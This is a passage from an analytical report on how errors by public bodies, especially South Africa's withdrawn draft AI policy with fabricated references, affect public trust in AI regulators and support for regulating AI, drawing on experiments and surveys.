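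| Fringe news site | 3.24 → 3.15 | 3.22 → 3.11 | 4.40 → 4.00 |
| Sports blog | 3.95 → 3.45 | 3.18 → 3.14 | 4.55 → 3.96 |

The agency lost trust in all three experiments, by 0.19, 0.13 and 0.63 standard deviations. Dawson and colleagues combined these into an estimate of 0.48, which looks too high, since an average weighted by the size of each experiment is about 0.39. The separate figures are more useful than any average because the state department lost several times as much trust as either national agency.

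There are at least two possible reasons for this. Americans already had opinions of the FDA and the CDC, but not of an unnamed state department. The third experiment also told participants that all three sources shared their political leanings, which may have raised their expectations. A little-known AI regulator is probably more like the state department than the FDA, so its losses could be nearer the larger figure, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

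No source gained trust from another's error in any of the experiments, including at least 18 other sources that participants rated, such as academic scientists, the federal government, Reuters and Fox News. The result was the same when the researchers looked only at how likely people were to use each source, so people were not turning to a rival as the next best option. This is fairly strong evidence against an immediate transfer of trust. Still, the FDA's lead over the fringe site shrank from 1.86 points to 1.56, so a rival can catch up a little without gaining trust.

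The evidence that one source's error lowers trust in all sources is weaker. In the first experiment, the FDA's error lowered trust in a sports blog by half a point, slightly more than it lowered trust in the FDA. In the third, the health department's error lowered trust in both the blog and the news site. In the second, trust in neither fell reliably, perhaps because people already had firm views on masks and the CDC. Dawson and colleagues thought of the general loss model only after seeing some of these results, but had published their predictions for the other three models in advance.

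The paper concludes that people who hear of an error lose trust in the whole media landscape. But trust in academic scientists and the federal government did not reliably change when the health agency erred, nor did trust in the FDA when the state department erred. Participants mostly lost trust in the sources they had just read about side by side. The tests on the additional sources used a stricter statistical standard and could have missed small losses. Even so, the bodies most at risk from an AI regulator's error may be those that appear in the same news story.

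A little-known agency may also lose trust because of other people's errors. When the fringe site erred in the third experiment, trust in the health department fell from 5.22 to 4.66. Trust in the FDA and the CDC did not reliably fall when the site or the blog erred. In research on water regulators, PytlikZillig et al. (2017) expected that people who know nothing specific about an institution would judge it by their general readiness to trust and their trust in government. If so, a new AI regulator would start with whatever trust people have in the government, and would lose trust when the government did, until people knew the regulator better.

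These experiments measured trust in sources of information, not legitimacy, because nobody asked participants whether a food company should obey the FDA. The stories also did not explain why the error happened, so some participants may have suspected dishonesty. Participants rated the sources within minutes, before any gradual shift towards a rival would have begun.

### When rivals might gain

An older experiment did find that rivals gained. For *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless (1992) asked some of 32 students to recall the names of politicians who had been involved in a scandal. These students trusted politicians in general less than the other students did, but trusted three particular politicians more. Schwarz and Bless explain that the disgraced politicians belong to the category "politicians in general", so recalling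 them lowers trust in that category. They cannot be part of somebody's impression of a different individual, so people compare that individual with them, which makes the individual look better.

A sample of thirty-two students is very small, but *Reducing context effects by adding context information* (Bless, Igou and colleagues, 2000) found the same pattern. Both effects became weaker when people also had other politicians in mind. If the pattern holds for regulators, an error by one AI regulator would lower trust in "AI regulators" as a group but make any particular other one look better. The FDA's rating did not rise after the state health department's error, which is the closest test of this in the newer experiments. But scandals usually involve dishonesty, and an honest politician contrasts more sharply with a corrupt one than a careful agency does with one that made a single mistake.

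Rivals may also gain when people see a source as politically biased. In the CDC experiment, the more participants thought politics influenced the agency, the less they tended to trust it (a correlation of -0.60) and the more they tended to trust the fringe site (0.43). The third experiment showed the same pattern, but weaker. Dawson and colleagues note that people may instead call a source political because they already distrust it. If perceived bias does cause these shifts in trust, an opponent who wants to move trust away from an AI regulator would do better to call its error partisan than incompetent.

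Politicians can also influence which body gets the blame. *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust*, a commentary on the United States after the pandemic, argues that distrust can fall on scientific agencies such as the CDC while trust in political leaders stays fairly high. It says leaders can encourage this by presenting a normal revision of scientific advice as incompetence or bad faith. This is an interpretation of events, not a test, but it gives a reason to doubt that an agency's error will always harm the government that appointed it.

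Good reputations may not spread, even though bad ones sometimes do. In *Building trust through messaging and new e government services in Kenya*, Chen et al. (2026) told people about a new online portal for public services and varied whether the provider was a trusted company, the government or both together. Learning about the partnership did not raise trust in the government. A regulator that tests models with a respected company's software may therefore not gain trust from the association.

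### From one government algorithm to another

Distrust can also spread between the tools that agencies use. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people on errors by government AI systems and human officials. They found that people who learn of one AI system's failure expect another to fail, but generalize less readily from one official's failure to another official. They called this difference "algorithmic transference".

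In one experiment, 502 Americans read that either an algorithm or a person had calculated unemployment benefits for the state of Michigan, and that a review had found most of the calculations wrong. So that everyone had the same starting point, they also read that 35–40% of such calculations nationwide were inaccurate. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Arkansas would get it wrong. The average was 5.44 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person.

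Longoni and colleagues argue that the gap arises because people tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as all alike, and treat AI systems as such a group. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms in this kind of job at 5.60 and that of people at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. The effect did not depend on participants' scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge, and it also appeared in a separate sample of people who worked or had trained in technology, so ignorance of AI does not explain it. The effect was stronger among people who felt uncomfortable with new technology.

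None of the experiments included a group that read about no failure, so participants might have expected algorithms to do badly from the start. A further experiment counts against that explanation. Some participants read that states used different contractors and that the states' algorithms had very little in common. Their estimate for the second algorithm was 4.64, versus 5.28 among those who had not read this, and was no longer reliably higher than the estimate for a person (4.45). This information should not have mattered if participants merely disliked algorithms.

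Human oversight also removed the effect. After reading that an unsupervised algorithm had failed in Michigan, participants rated the risk of error at 5.39 for another algorithm in Ohio, but at 4.30 if the Ohio algorithm assisted a person who made the final decision. The lower rating was about the same as the 4.60 for a person after a different person had failed.

The spread of distrust can affect how people deal with a regulator. In another experiment, people read about a supposed audit of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises banks and lenders on behalf of their customers. The audit had found that either the bureau's language-processing algorithm or a member of its staff had mishandled most consumer complaints. People who read about the algorithm thought a similar error more likely at their own state's consumer protection agency (5.32, against 4.40 among those who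 read about the staff member). They were also less willing to send that agency a complaint if it used an algorithm.

The largest difference was in trust. In an experiment, 200 people were told that a county police department in Pennsylvania had used either an algorithm or a person to monitor and prevent child abuse, and had failed. They then rated how much they would trust a police department in Rhode Island that used the same method. The average rating was 2.52 for an algorithm and 4.02 for a person. Longoni and colleagues conclude that transference may harm trust in government, but they estimate that the expectation of another failure accounted for only 0.36 of the 1.50-point difference. Much of the rest may be discomfort with using an algorithm for this work at all, which people could have felt before any failure.

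Other experiments also show that doubts about one AI system extend to others, but they provide less clear evidence on whether human failures spread less. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) cites earlier work on a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had used a poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones. In the paper's own experiment, 240 people used one AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Each additional ten points in a person's estimate of the system's accuracy on one task was associated with a starting estimate three to four points higher on the next, although its real accuracy differed between tasks.

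Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied misconduct instead of error in *The AI Double Standard*. About 720 Americans read about a personal assistant, either human or a chatbot, that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. This damaged the moral reputation of chatbot assistants and human assistants to a similar extent. In a second experiment, where the assistant had a name and participants judged all AIs and all humans, the damage spread only among AIs. People evidently don't blame humanity for one bad assistant, but they may well blame other assistants. Similarly, one dishonest official at an AI regulator could damage the reputation of officials at other regulators.

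Generalising from one algorithm to another is sometimes reasonable. Longoni and colleagues argue that government AI systems are unlikely to be similar, because agencies build their own or buy them from different companies. But if two agencies rent the same language model from the same company, its failure at one is evidence about how it may perform at the other.

### AI in government and the sense of control

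AI in government can make people uneasy even when it works well. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked 1,198 people in the UK to imagine how their country handled tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some versions, officials did the work slowly and with occasional mistakes. In others, an AI system did it faster and more cheaply. The remaining versions described the same benefits but added one of three problems: the government had come to depend on the AI, citizens could not effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could find out how it reached them.

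Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised the feeling that citizens were losing control over important decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the text also described a problem, trust fell below its level under human officials, and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4, whichever problem it was. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

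Because the questions were about the government as a whole, these results are evidence that a problem with one agency's AI can affect trust well beyond that agency. The results probably exaggerate the effect, because the versions with problems used strong language, such as "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", and the version about dependence in the tax office also described systematic errors that the remaining staff could not trace. Someone who reads a brief news report about a flawed document would learn much less about what had gone wrong.

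### If an AI regulator's own tool fails

Bodies that work on AI policy have had accidents with AI tools, but none of these experiments covers such a case, so their results can only support a prediction. Suppose an AI regulator had used a language model that produced the six false references in the earlier example, and an official had signed the report without checking them.

If a regulator's officials made a mistake while using AI, they would probably get most of the blame. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) includes an experiment in which 219 people judged human experts who had worked with AI support. When the expert failed, people trusted the expert less, but their trust in the AI did not reliably change. The researchers did not test whether the two reactions differed by more than chance, so this evidence is only suggestive.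 An AI regulator may also lose more trust than a food regulator that made the same mistake, because knowing when to rely on AI is part of its job.

Distrust would spread more to other agencies that use AI than to other regulators. People who had read about the invented references would be quicker to suspect a tax office's chatbot than an aviation inspector. An AI regulator in another country could also lose trust if people assumed it used similar tools.

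How far distrust spreads could depend on what the regulator blames for its failure. In one of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, people expected a second failure more after an algorithm erred (5.14) than after a person (4.46) or a company (4.21) did. A regulator that blames its software may therefore cast doubt on every other agency's software, while one that admits it failed to check the references may confine more of the distrust to itself. It would lose little by admitting this, since blaming a lack of resources did not help the Danish regulators either.

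Promising human oversight may work less well here than it did in the Michigan and Ohio experiment, where the first algorithm had failed without supervision, so adding it was a real change. In this case an official had already signed the report, and the public would have reason to compare this case with the tax office in Wuttke and colleagues' survey, where officials signed whatever the AI proposed. Promising a specific new check would be more convincing, for example that a named person opens every reference before publication.

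An independent laboratory would probably not gain trust merely because the regulator had lost some, though it might if it had found the false references itself. The effect on support for regulation is harder to predict, because the error is also evidence about AI. It could make people trust the regulator less but worry more about AI, which they want somebody to regulate.

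## AI oversight bodies that erred in public

South Africa's government made almost the same mistake as the hypothetical AI agency with six false references. On 10 April 2026, its Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national AI policy for public comment. Sixteen days later the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because at least six of its 67 references cited articles that did not exist. The department writes policy and does not regulate AI developers, so its error damaged the country's plans for governing AI before a dedicated AI regulator existed.

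Other public bodies have also published bad references. Some have missed deadlines or reversed decisions about AI, though it is less clear that those were mistakes.

### Six articles that did not exist

The department began work on the policy in 2024, and the 86-page draft went through many versions before Cabinet approved it for publication. News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) made the error public on 25 April. Reporters for the South African news site had gone through the reference list and contacted the journals' editors. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* replied that it had never published the cited article, or anything by an author with the first author's surname. The editors of two other journals could not find the articles attributed to their journals either. Another reference cited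 an "AI Policy Journal", which does not seem to exist. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, independently checked three of the references and concluded that they were made up.

News24 reported at least six false references but could not establish the exact number. Malatsi later told members of parliament (MPs) that there were at most six. Six is 9% of the whole list, but the list includes submissions to the government's own inquiry as well as academic articles. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) put the share of academic sources that were fictitious at 10% or more.

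News24 may not have been the first to complain. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that an organisation called Article One wrote to Malatsi about problems with the draft the day before News24 published its report. Malatsi told Parliament that the department learned of the false references only because of News24.

Finding this error took no technical skill, and many officials had the chance. As The Next Web points out, the draft had passed through civil servants, expert consultations, a ministerial review and Cabinet, and nobody had checked the references. Whitehead (2026) took the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* from Malatsi's explanation that September.

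### The institutions in the draft

Three published accounts differ on which new bodies the policy would have created, and only an ethics board appears in all of them. News24 lists an AI Ethics Board, an AI Safety Institute and an "AI Insurance Superfund" to compensate people harmed by AI. The news portal GMX lists a national AI commission, an ethics board and an AI regulatory authority. The law firm Michalsons describes an AI Office, an AI Ombudsperson and an Ethics Board, which would work with the existing regulators of communications, competition and personal data.

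TechCabal's *South Africa chose flexibility over control in its new AI policy* (2026), published the day before the draft, says the country had decided to rely on existing regulators, such as the one for financial firms, instead of creating a new one. This need not contradict the other accounts, since a government can set up several coordinating bodies and still leave enforcement to existing regulators. TechCabal contrasts the policy with a Nigerian bill that would require licences, audits and annual impact assessments for high-risk AI systems, and with a Kenyan bill that would make some deepfakes a crime. By that comparison, the plan South Africa withdrew was one of the lighter ones for AI regulation in Africa.

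The plan was also at an early stage. The Government Gazette's *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) scheduled the 2026/27 financial year for publishing guidelines, setting the first requirements for high-risk uses and adopting strategies for each sector. The government would only begin to design the new institutions that year, and it still had to find the money for them. The error could only make people less willing to let this department create these bodies. It cannot have reduced the legitimacy of the bodies themselves, because they didn't exist yet.

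### Two replies in two days

When News24 asked about the references, the department said it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance, integrity or direction. This type of response, a justification, did fairly well in the Danish experiment. But the participants in that experiment could not check the claim, whereas News24's readers could compare the department's reply with the journal editors' replies in the same article.

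Malatsi took the opposite position the next day. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes the minister's statement at length. Malatsi said that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility, and that the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. Malatsi said that the department had fallen below an acceptable standard, promised consequences for the people who had drafted and checked the document, and called the lapse proof that people must supervise AI closely. Reuters reported the story internationally the following day in *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

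The second reply was probably the better one. The guilt was easy to prove, and the experiments with the accountant support apologising in such cases. The minister also promised action, as some of the Danish regulators did, but he promised to punish people rather than add staff. Nobody has tested whether the public responds to both promises in the same way. Malatsi's statement came after the department had played down the problem, which some people may have taken as a sign of dishonesty.

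In the statement's heading, the minister referred to the "integrity" of the draft policy, according to the law firm Fasken (2026). The word there meant that the document was sound, not that its writers were honest. The honesty of the department's staff came into question a month later.

### Carelessness or concealment

On 26 May Malatsi and two senior officials appeared before the parliamentary committee that oversees the department. In its notice of the meeting, the Parliament of South Africa (2026) said the committee took a serious view of the matter. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the department's director-general, told MPs that she had suspended two officials, who had since acknowledged that ChatGPT was used to edit the document. Nobody had disclosed this during drafting. Malatsi suggested that the failure to disclose the use of AI, more than the use itself, had turned a drafting mistake into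 a credibility problem.

If officials deliberately hid their use of ChatGPT, that was a failure of integrity. The department itself was mostly careless, because it relied on staff to disclose their use of AI and had no system for checking what they submitted. When MPs asked whether the blame could end with two people, Malatsi accepted this and said the department had both a "systems challenge" and a "people challenge". An outsider could therefore think the two officials were dishonest but the department was only careless.

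Jordan-Dyani also told MPs that the false references originated in a Chilean document, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background material. This is hard to believe, because four of the five references that News24 printed have "South Africa" in the title and the fifth has "Africa", and a Chilean document would be unlikely to cite any of them. ChatGPT could have invented them while officials were translating or editing. When the committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, asked whether the references in the policy had come from the Chilean document, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it and said this was still under investigation.

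The most damaging evidence about the department's competence came from the minister. MPs asked whether bringing in outside experts amounted to an admission that the government lacked the ability to lead policy on such a fast-moving subject. "The truth of the matter is we don't," Malatsi replied, meaning that it did not have that ability. Unlike the false references, his answer was direct evidence about skill. Before the error, the department's head of AI policy, Dumisani Sondlo, had already described the drafting as "an act of acknowledging that we don't know enough", according to The Next Web. The false references drew attention to a weakness that the department already knew about.

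### What critics asked for

Some people wanted a different policy before anyone had found the error. On 16 April the investor Stafford Masie attacked the draft in an open letter to Malatsi, *South Africa’s AI moment is now* (2026), and warned that the country risked wasting its opportunity. News24 had not yet reported the false references, so Masie could not have been reacting to them. Any count of the critics in May whom the error turned against AI regulation would have to leave out those who already disliked the policy in April.

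After the error, the most prominent demands were for accountability and a better draft. The African National Congress (ANC), the country's largest party, called for Malatsi to appear before Parliament and explain who had written and checked the document. *ANC wants Malatsi dragged to Parly over botched draft AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the party also wanted the department to commit to a redraft based on human expertise, real consultation and "rigorous evidence". The ANC complained that officials were replacing intellectual work with the output of AI tools. It governs in a coalition with Malatsi's party, the Democratic Alliance, but the two are also rivals, so it had reason both to embarrass the minister and to want the policy to succeed.

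Researchers mostly criticised how officials had used AI. Anné Verhoef, who directs an AI centre at North-West University, told News24 that producing false references without mentioning AI pointed to irresponsible and possibly unethical use of the technology. Fourie thought governments could benefit from AI tools if people supervised them closely. In Currency's *SA’s AI policy needs a reboot*, Dirk Brand, a legal consultant who has published research on responsible AI in government, called the false references a serious failure but no reason to abandon the policy.

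Others saw a chance to change the policy's content. Ndlovu (2026), in *The AI policy that AI broke*, argued that the department could now write a version based more on practical experience and less on abstract theory. A senior lecturer in cyber law went further in The African Mirror, arguing that calling the episode an embarrassment missed the point. In the lecturer's view, the false references had exposed failures in the department's research and in the reliability of the information it gave the public, and the draft policy was not equipped to govern either.

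None of these people argued that the error was a reason to leave AI unregulated. This is only weak evidence against premise 3a, that lower legitimacy reduces support for the oversight regime. Politicians, academics and technology journalists follow AI policy because they think it matters, and their views may differ from the public's. Someone who wanted no policy also had little reason to write after 26 April, because the withdrawal had already given them that.

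### An unpaid panel and a later deadline

Malatsi appointed a panel of seven outside experts to review the policy. Its chair, Benjamin Rosman, leads an AI institute at the University of the Witwatersrand. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) calls the panel independent. Its members declared their conflicts of interest and work without pay. They examine the draft's positions, evidence and references and recommend changes, but the department writes the text. According to ITWeb, officials told MPs that the panel advises the minister, who takes its recommendations to the department's drafting team.

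The panel is not an independent technical body in the sense of premise 3b, because the minister chose its members, its only funding is what the department spends on its logistics, and it exists to help with one document. Still, the error did lead the government to ask outsiders to check its work, as premise 3b would predict on a small scale. But the request came from the embarrassed minister, so it is evidence of how politicians protect themselves, not of what the public wanted.

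MPs complained that the department's presentation was too brief and focused on remedies instead of what had gone wrong, ITWeb reported. The department told them that withdrawing the policy had been "a necessary act of accountability", according to The Citizen, and that it had to discipline those responsible to rebuild public trust. It also introduced internal rules for staff who use AI and began work with the National School of Government on guidance for other departments.

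Cabinet approved the withdrawal on 5 June. A minister in the presidency said the government wanted to rework the policy so that it would set national standards for the ethical use of AI (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). When the formal notice followed on 12 June, the internal investigation was still going on and the two officials were still suspended (ITWeb, 2026). Jordan-Dyani had told MPs that suspension was not a finding of guilt, that she did not want scapegoats, and that she hoped to finish within 60 days.

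Malatsi remained in office. In April the minister accepted responsibility for the lack of "robust oversight". Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, quotes the minister as telling a government technology conference in September that "from my side" the feedback to the department had been very robust since the first draft. Both statements could be true if the minister's office commented on the policy's ideas and ignored its references, but the second shifts more of the blame to officials.

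The new draft, meanwhile, became later and later:

| Date of the plan | Draft goes to Cabinet | Public comment begins |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| After the hearing in May 2026 | November–December 2026 | January 2027 |
| October 2026 | By March 2027 | After Cabinet has considered it |

The last row comes from *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). If the department keeps to this plan and Cabinet takes until March, the public will be able to comment about a year later than it first could. This delay is the clearest effect of the error on AI regulation in South Africa, and it happened without anyone changing their mind about whether to regulate. Malatsi had set the earlier timetable partly to avoid a long gap without a policy.

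The delay does not necessarily mean that the department has become less competent, because a team that now checks every source and listens to seven experts should take longer than one that did neither. MPs still have reason to be suspicious. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that in November the officials rewriting the policy told the committee they had no mandate to brief it. The first draft had gone wrong partly because officials did not say how they were writing it.

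### Looser guidelines or a binding law

The content of the policy may be changing too. In July, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the government would issue guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy. The withdrawn draft had also planned national guidelines and sector strategies, and TechCabal had called it flexible before anyone knew about the references, so the new plan is not clearly a retreat from central regulation, though a supporter of premise 3a might cite it as one. The government could have moved further toward sector strategies because of the error or the experts' advice, or because it had always preferred to.

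The parliamentary committee that heard in November that officials could not brief it also weighed a stricter measure, a dedicated AI Act, according to *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026). An act would bind companies and public bodies, whereas a policy mainly sets out what the government intends to do. Sangoni-Diko, the committee's chair, had already defended regulation in general. *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a July speech at an event held by the technology investors Naspers and Prosus, in which the chair argued that countries should see AI governance as a strategic advantage and not as a brake on innovation.

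The error did not turn Sangoni-Diko, an influential critic of the department, against AI regulation. The committee chair questioned the department's conduct in May and argued for AI governance two months later. But committee chairs have their own reasons to favour laws, which their committees help to write, so this one example is weak evidence about voters.

The redraft was still under way when Rosman discussed it in early December in TechCentral's interview *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026).

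### Claims about public trust

Many people have said that the error damaged public trust in the department. Fourie predicted that doubts about the references would spread to the whole document. Malisa-van der Walt (2026), in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa’s AI policy*, wrote that the new draft would have to win that trust back, and officials gave the same reason for disciplining staff. Experiments on errors and perceived competence make these claims plausible, but none of them is a measurement of public trust. A hostile article shows what its writer thinks, and a ministry that wants to look serious about discipline has a reason to describe the public as disappointed.

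Surveys from before and after 25 April, with another ministry as a comparison, could have measured the loss only if people knew which department was responsible. South Africans who followed the story may remember only that "the government" published false references, and a question about the department alone would then miss some of the damage.

Opinion surveys would also need separate questions about the minister, the department and the policy. After the hearing, a citizen could reasonably think that Malatsi handled the matter honestly, that the officials were careless, and that the policy was a good idea. A single question about trust in the government's approach to AI would combine all three judgments.

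### False references at other bodies

Comparing the Department of Communications with Home Affairs, another South African ministry, would be of little use because Home Affairs had a similar accident. To a Cabinet-approved policy paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, it added a list of references, some of which an AI tool had apparently invented. According to the AI Incident Database's *South African Home Affairs Revised White Paper Reportedly Included Fictitious References*, the department replied that the paper itself did not cite these works. It withdrew the list but not the paper, suspended two senior officials, and commissioned an independent review of its policy documents since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

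Home Affairs does not govern AI, but its response can be roughly compared with Malatsi's. Malatsi withdrew a whole policy over its references, although the Department of Communications had first said that they did not matter and that the substance of the draft was sound. Home Affairs withdrew only the reference list and kept its policy, arguing that nothing in it depended on the false sources. If that was true, the response was proportionate and spared the public a long delay. But a reader cannot easily tell whether officials added a decorative list to honest work or whether AI wrote more of the document than they admit. The outside review of older documents was a way to find out, and Home Affairs extended it well beyond the paper that caused the trouble.

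In a European case closer to AI governance, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published threat reports in which 26 of 492 footnotes were reportedly wrong. That is about 5%, compared with at least 9% in the South African draft. ENISA is not an AI regulator, but its reports serve much the same purpose as those of the UK AI Security Institute. Wrong footnotes are a competence failure, though more from carelessness than from lack of expertise, and they matter more to an agency that publishes such reports than to one that issues licences. They do not prove that ENISA described the threats wrongly.

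These cases also affect how much anyone should conclude from the South African error. Ndlovu points out that invented citations have turned up in American courts and Australian government reports, and Brand compares the draft policy with documents that lawyers have submitted to judges. In the earlier example, competent regulators made an error in only 1% of years and incompetent ones in 10%, so a single error lowered the belief that the regulator was competent from 0.80 to 0.29. If careless use of AI is now so common that competent regulators make such errors in 5% of years, the belief should fall only to 0.67.

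A body that governs AI has less excuse than a court or an immigration department, however. By 2026 it was well known that language models tend to invent sources, and an office writing rules for AI should have known this better than most. The lower error rate is therefore probably closer to the truth for AI regulators, even if it is too low for other public bodies. So the South African error is still fairly strong evidence that the department did not check its work, and perhaps that it did not understand the tools it wanted to regulate.

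### Delays and reversals that may not be errors

The EU's AI Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which AI systems count as high-risk, the category with the strictest rules for products and uses. The Commission missed the deadline, and anyone could see this because the date was in the law. Companies preparing for the rules had good reason to complain, but outsiders could not tell whether the cause was poor management, too few staff or the difficulty of the subject. As with the hypothetical agency's late decision, whether this was a visible competence failure depends on what people blame for it.

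The Commission had already proposed, in November 2025, to postpone the high-risk rules themselves. Postponement is a policy choice, since the European Parliament and the member states have to agree to it, but the case for giving companies longer to comply would have been weaker if officials had finished the guidelines and technical standards on time. The delay is therefore consistent with several accounts. Critics can call it a consequence of incompetence, or accuse the Commission of giving in to industry, which would be an integrity failure. Supporters can call it sensible to delay rules that firms do not yet know how to follow.

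The Commission's case also shows that an administrative failure can weaken regulation without any change in public opinion, as happened in South Africa. Companies gained time in both places, but the South African government withdrew a plan that had no legal force, while the Commission proposed to delay duties that were already law.

A case in the United States looks more like over-regulation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Users who lost access would have noticed at once, and a quick reversal can look like an admission of error, although a regulator also reverses its order when the maker of a dangerous product has fixed it. If the department had misread the evidence about the models, the order was a competence failure. If it wanted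 time to test them, or used the order to obtain new safeguards, the order may have worked as intended, and its critics are objecting to the policy.

To tell these explanations apart, outsiders need to know what changed between the order and the models' return. New safeguards or new test results would support the department. If it restored the same models on the same evidence, either the order or the decision to lift it was probably wrong. Outsiders can check this if the regulator publishes its reasons on both dates. Keeping the reasons secret makes it harder to convince people that even a justified reversal was not a blunder.

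## Whether lower trust reduces support for AI regulation

None of the prominent critics of South Africa's draft policy used the false references to argue against regulating AI, but voters may react differently. According to premise 3a, some people who stop accepting a regulator's authority also stop supporting the oversight regime. Nobody appears to have tested this by telling people about an AI regulator's error and then asking how much they want AI regulated. The closest evidence comes from surveys that compare people who trust their government with people who do not.

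### Support for regulation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was 5.28, and every country's average was above the midpoint of 4.

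People with high confidence in their national government scored only 0.12 points higher on support for AI regulation than people with low confidence, after the researchers adjusted for country, age, education, income and several attitudes. The true gap could plausibly be between -0.03 and 0.28. Even if confidence causes support, an error that moved someone from high to low confidence would probably reduce their support by less than a third of a point. The gap was larger between people with different views of AI itself, as those who saw it mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

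The question did not specify who would regulate AI, which may be why confidence in government made so little difference. Someone who thinks ministers are incompetent can still strongly agree that AI requires regulation if they have a court or the United Nations in mind as the regulator.

### Choosing between two proposals

The rest of the survey did specify who would write the rules. It was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of options and researchers work out from the choices how much each feature matters. Here the options were proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. Each proposal had three features, which a computer set at random:

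- purpose: to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation
- who would develop the rules: government authorities or technology firms
- level: national or international

Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals and chose one from each pair. A computer set each proposal's features at random, so proposals from governments and firms were alike on average in every other way. If participants chose the government proposals more often, it must be because they preferred government.

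People only slightly preferred government proposals to proposals from firms, choosing them 2.9 percentage points more often. They chose safety proposals 12.5 points more often than innovation proposals. These figures slightly understate the preferences because the two proposals in a pair often shared a feature. People chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time when the pair differed in purpose, and the government proposal about 52% of the time when it differed in who would write the rules.

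The averages hide large differences between countries. In the last two columns of this table, a positive number means that people preferred safety or government:

| Country | Support for regulating AI (1–7) | Safety over innovation (points) | Government over firms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | +1.3 | +10.5 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 |
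| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | -2.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | -3.0 |
| India | 4.77 | +3.0 | +1.6 |

South Africans clearly wanted rules that put safety first, but had no reliable preference about who should write them. The 3.0-point lean towards firms could be due to chance. They answered four months before the government withdrew its AI policy, so the false references cannot explain why they were lukewarm about government. Lundgren and Tallberg link the results for Brazil and South Africa to earlier research that found people look to other bodies where the state is poorly equipped to govern complex technologies.

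The South African figures could serve as a baseline, since nobody ran a survey specifically for the policy beforehand. But a second survey of the same size would have a good chance of detecting a shift only if it were at least about seven points, more than twice the average preference for government across the seven countries. It would also need a comparison country, since opinions of AI may have changed everywhere in 2026.

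People with more confidence in their government leaned further towards government, and away from firms, on who should be in charge. Together with the weak link between confidence and general support for regulation, this suggests that people who lose trust in government change their minds more readily about who should write the rules than about whether to have rules. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

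The experiment is a limited test of premise 3a for three reasons. Participants did not hear about an error, and they were asked about their confidence in the whole national government, not in an AI regulator. The experiment also compares different people, who may differ in ways the researchers did not measure, whereas premise 3a is about people who change their minds.

The only alternative to government was self-regulation by technology firms. Someone who had lost faith in a regulator and wanted an independent technical body could not choose one, and might have picked government because they liked self-regulation even less. The slight preference for government therefore shows only how it compares with the companies. The proposals also specified who would develop the rules, but regulators make many of their visible errors when applying rules, for instance when testing a model.

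### A survey that gives a different answer

The 2023 American survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed seems to contradict these results only if the analysis controls for trust in AI companies and AI products. People with more trust in government were then more likely to favour slowing AI development and banning some systems. Without those controls, the link disappeared or reversed.

The result also depends on how they measured trust. One question asked how far people trusted governments as one of the "parts" of AI systems. A broader index averaged the answer with answers to two other questions, on whether governments have the power to regulate AI development and whether they can enforce the rules effectively. The table shows how support changed, in standard deviations, with each extra standard deviation of trust in government:

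| Measure of trust in government | Slowing AI development | Banning some AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Single question, no adjustment | -0.28 | -0.20 |
| Three-question index, no adjustment | -0.05 | -0.01 |
| Single question, equal trust in firms and AI | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Three-question index, equal trust in firms and AI | +0.23 | +0.20 |

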